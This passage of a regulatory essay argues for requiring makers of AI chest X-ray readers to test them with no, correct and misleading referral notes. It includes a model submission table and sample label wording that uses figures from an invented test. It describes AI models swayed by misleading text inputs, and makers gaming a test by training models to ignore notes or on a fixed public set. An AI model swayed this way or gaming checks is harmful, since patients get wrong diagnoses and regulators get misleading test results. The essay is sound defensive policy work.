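CLAIM, a 2020 checklist for AI in medical imaging that was updated in 2024, includes items on describing the model's inputs, analysing its robustness and examining the cases it got wrong. A misleading-note test would fit under robustness, but an author could also satisfy that item by testing only blurred images.

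### The case for and against a specific requirement

The best argument for a specific requirement is that the general duties let the maker choose the test, and the maker has little commercial reason to look for this weakness. Two companies could both report that their product is robust when one tested it with misleading notes and the other with different scanner settings, and a hospital could not compare the two products. Testing with misleading notes is also cheap by the standards of medical device research, because a maker can rerun past scans with different text. The FDA also has a precedent in its 2004 guidance on imaging drugs, which recommended separate readings with and without clinical information.

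However, a badly designed requirement could make products worse. If regulators set a maximum error rate only for cases with misleading notes, a maker could pass by training the AI to ignore every note. Regulators would also have to define a misleading note, or a maker could improve its score by choosing implausible ones. A fixed public set of notes would solve that problem only until developers trained their models on it.

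Only a test of a specialised product can show whether it behaves differently from the models in the published studies. Some makers will object that those models are mostly general-purpose, and that many are old and poor at reading images. This is a fair reason to avoid a pass mark based on those studies, but a weak one for avoiding the test.

A narrow reporting rule would keep most of the benefit. Makers of any product that processes clinical text along with an image would have to test it on the same images with no note, correct notes and misleading notes, and publish its accuracy and the underlying counts for each condition. A regulator could add a pass mark once it had comparable results from several products. Detectors that never receive text would be exempt because notes cannot affect their output.

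### A model submission file

The file below is for an AI reader sold in the United States and the EU that takes a chest X-ray and a referral note as input. "Required" means that law already in force mandates the item for at least some such products. "Recommended" means that a regulator advises it in guidance, including draft guidance. "Inferred" means that none of these documents specifically requires or recommends the item, but it follows from the evidence on deference.

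| Item | What the maker submits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Intended inputs | Every text field the software reads, who fills it in, and whether a hospital can disconnect the note | Recommended by the FDA; separating symptoms from suspected diagnoses is inferred |
| Missing notes | What the software does with an empty field or a placeholder such as "See Comments", with test results | The explanation is recommended; the test is inferred |
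| Wrong notes | An entry in the risk file, the possible harm to patients, and the controls that reduce it | Risk management is required; naming this hazard is inferred |
| Reference standard | How the maker established the diagnosis, and what clinical information the assessors had | Recommended by the FDA; hiding the note from assessors is inferred |
| AI alone, by condition | Accuracy on the same images with no note, a neutral note, a correct note and a misleading note, with counts and margins of error | Accuracy testing is recommended; the division by note is inferred |
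| Clinicians with the AI | Accuracy with and without the AI, for correct and misleading notes | Evidence of improvement is required for US detectors under the special controls; the misleading notes are inferred |
| Labelling | Directions for use, known limitations, and a statement on each report of the text the AI received | Directions are required; limitations are recommended; the statement is inferred |
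| Monitoring | Incident reports, checks for changes in the input, and regular comparisons of readings with and without the note | Incident reports are required; input checks are recommended; the comparisons are inferred |
| Updates | The version tested, the changes planned, and a repeat of the tests with correct and misleading notes | Recording the version is recommended; repeating both note tests is inferred |

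The last item needs care if the maker plans to retrain the model. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance on plans that let a maker get specified changes authorised in advance. The plan should set limits for performance with misleading notes and with correct notes, and the maker should withhold any update that breaches either limit.

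With the results of the invented 400-case test, the label could read:

"This software reads the referral note. In testing, it was right in 75% of cases without a note, 84% with a correct note and 61% with a misleading note. When a misleading note changed a right answer to a wrong one, the new answer matched the note in three out of four cases. Users should check that the reported finding is visible on the image."

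In its draft guidance on AI devices, the FDA warns that telling users about a significant risk may not be enough to control it. A manufacturer that gets these results should also change the product, for example by showing the AI's reading of the image alone beside the reading that also used the note.
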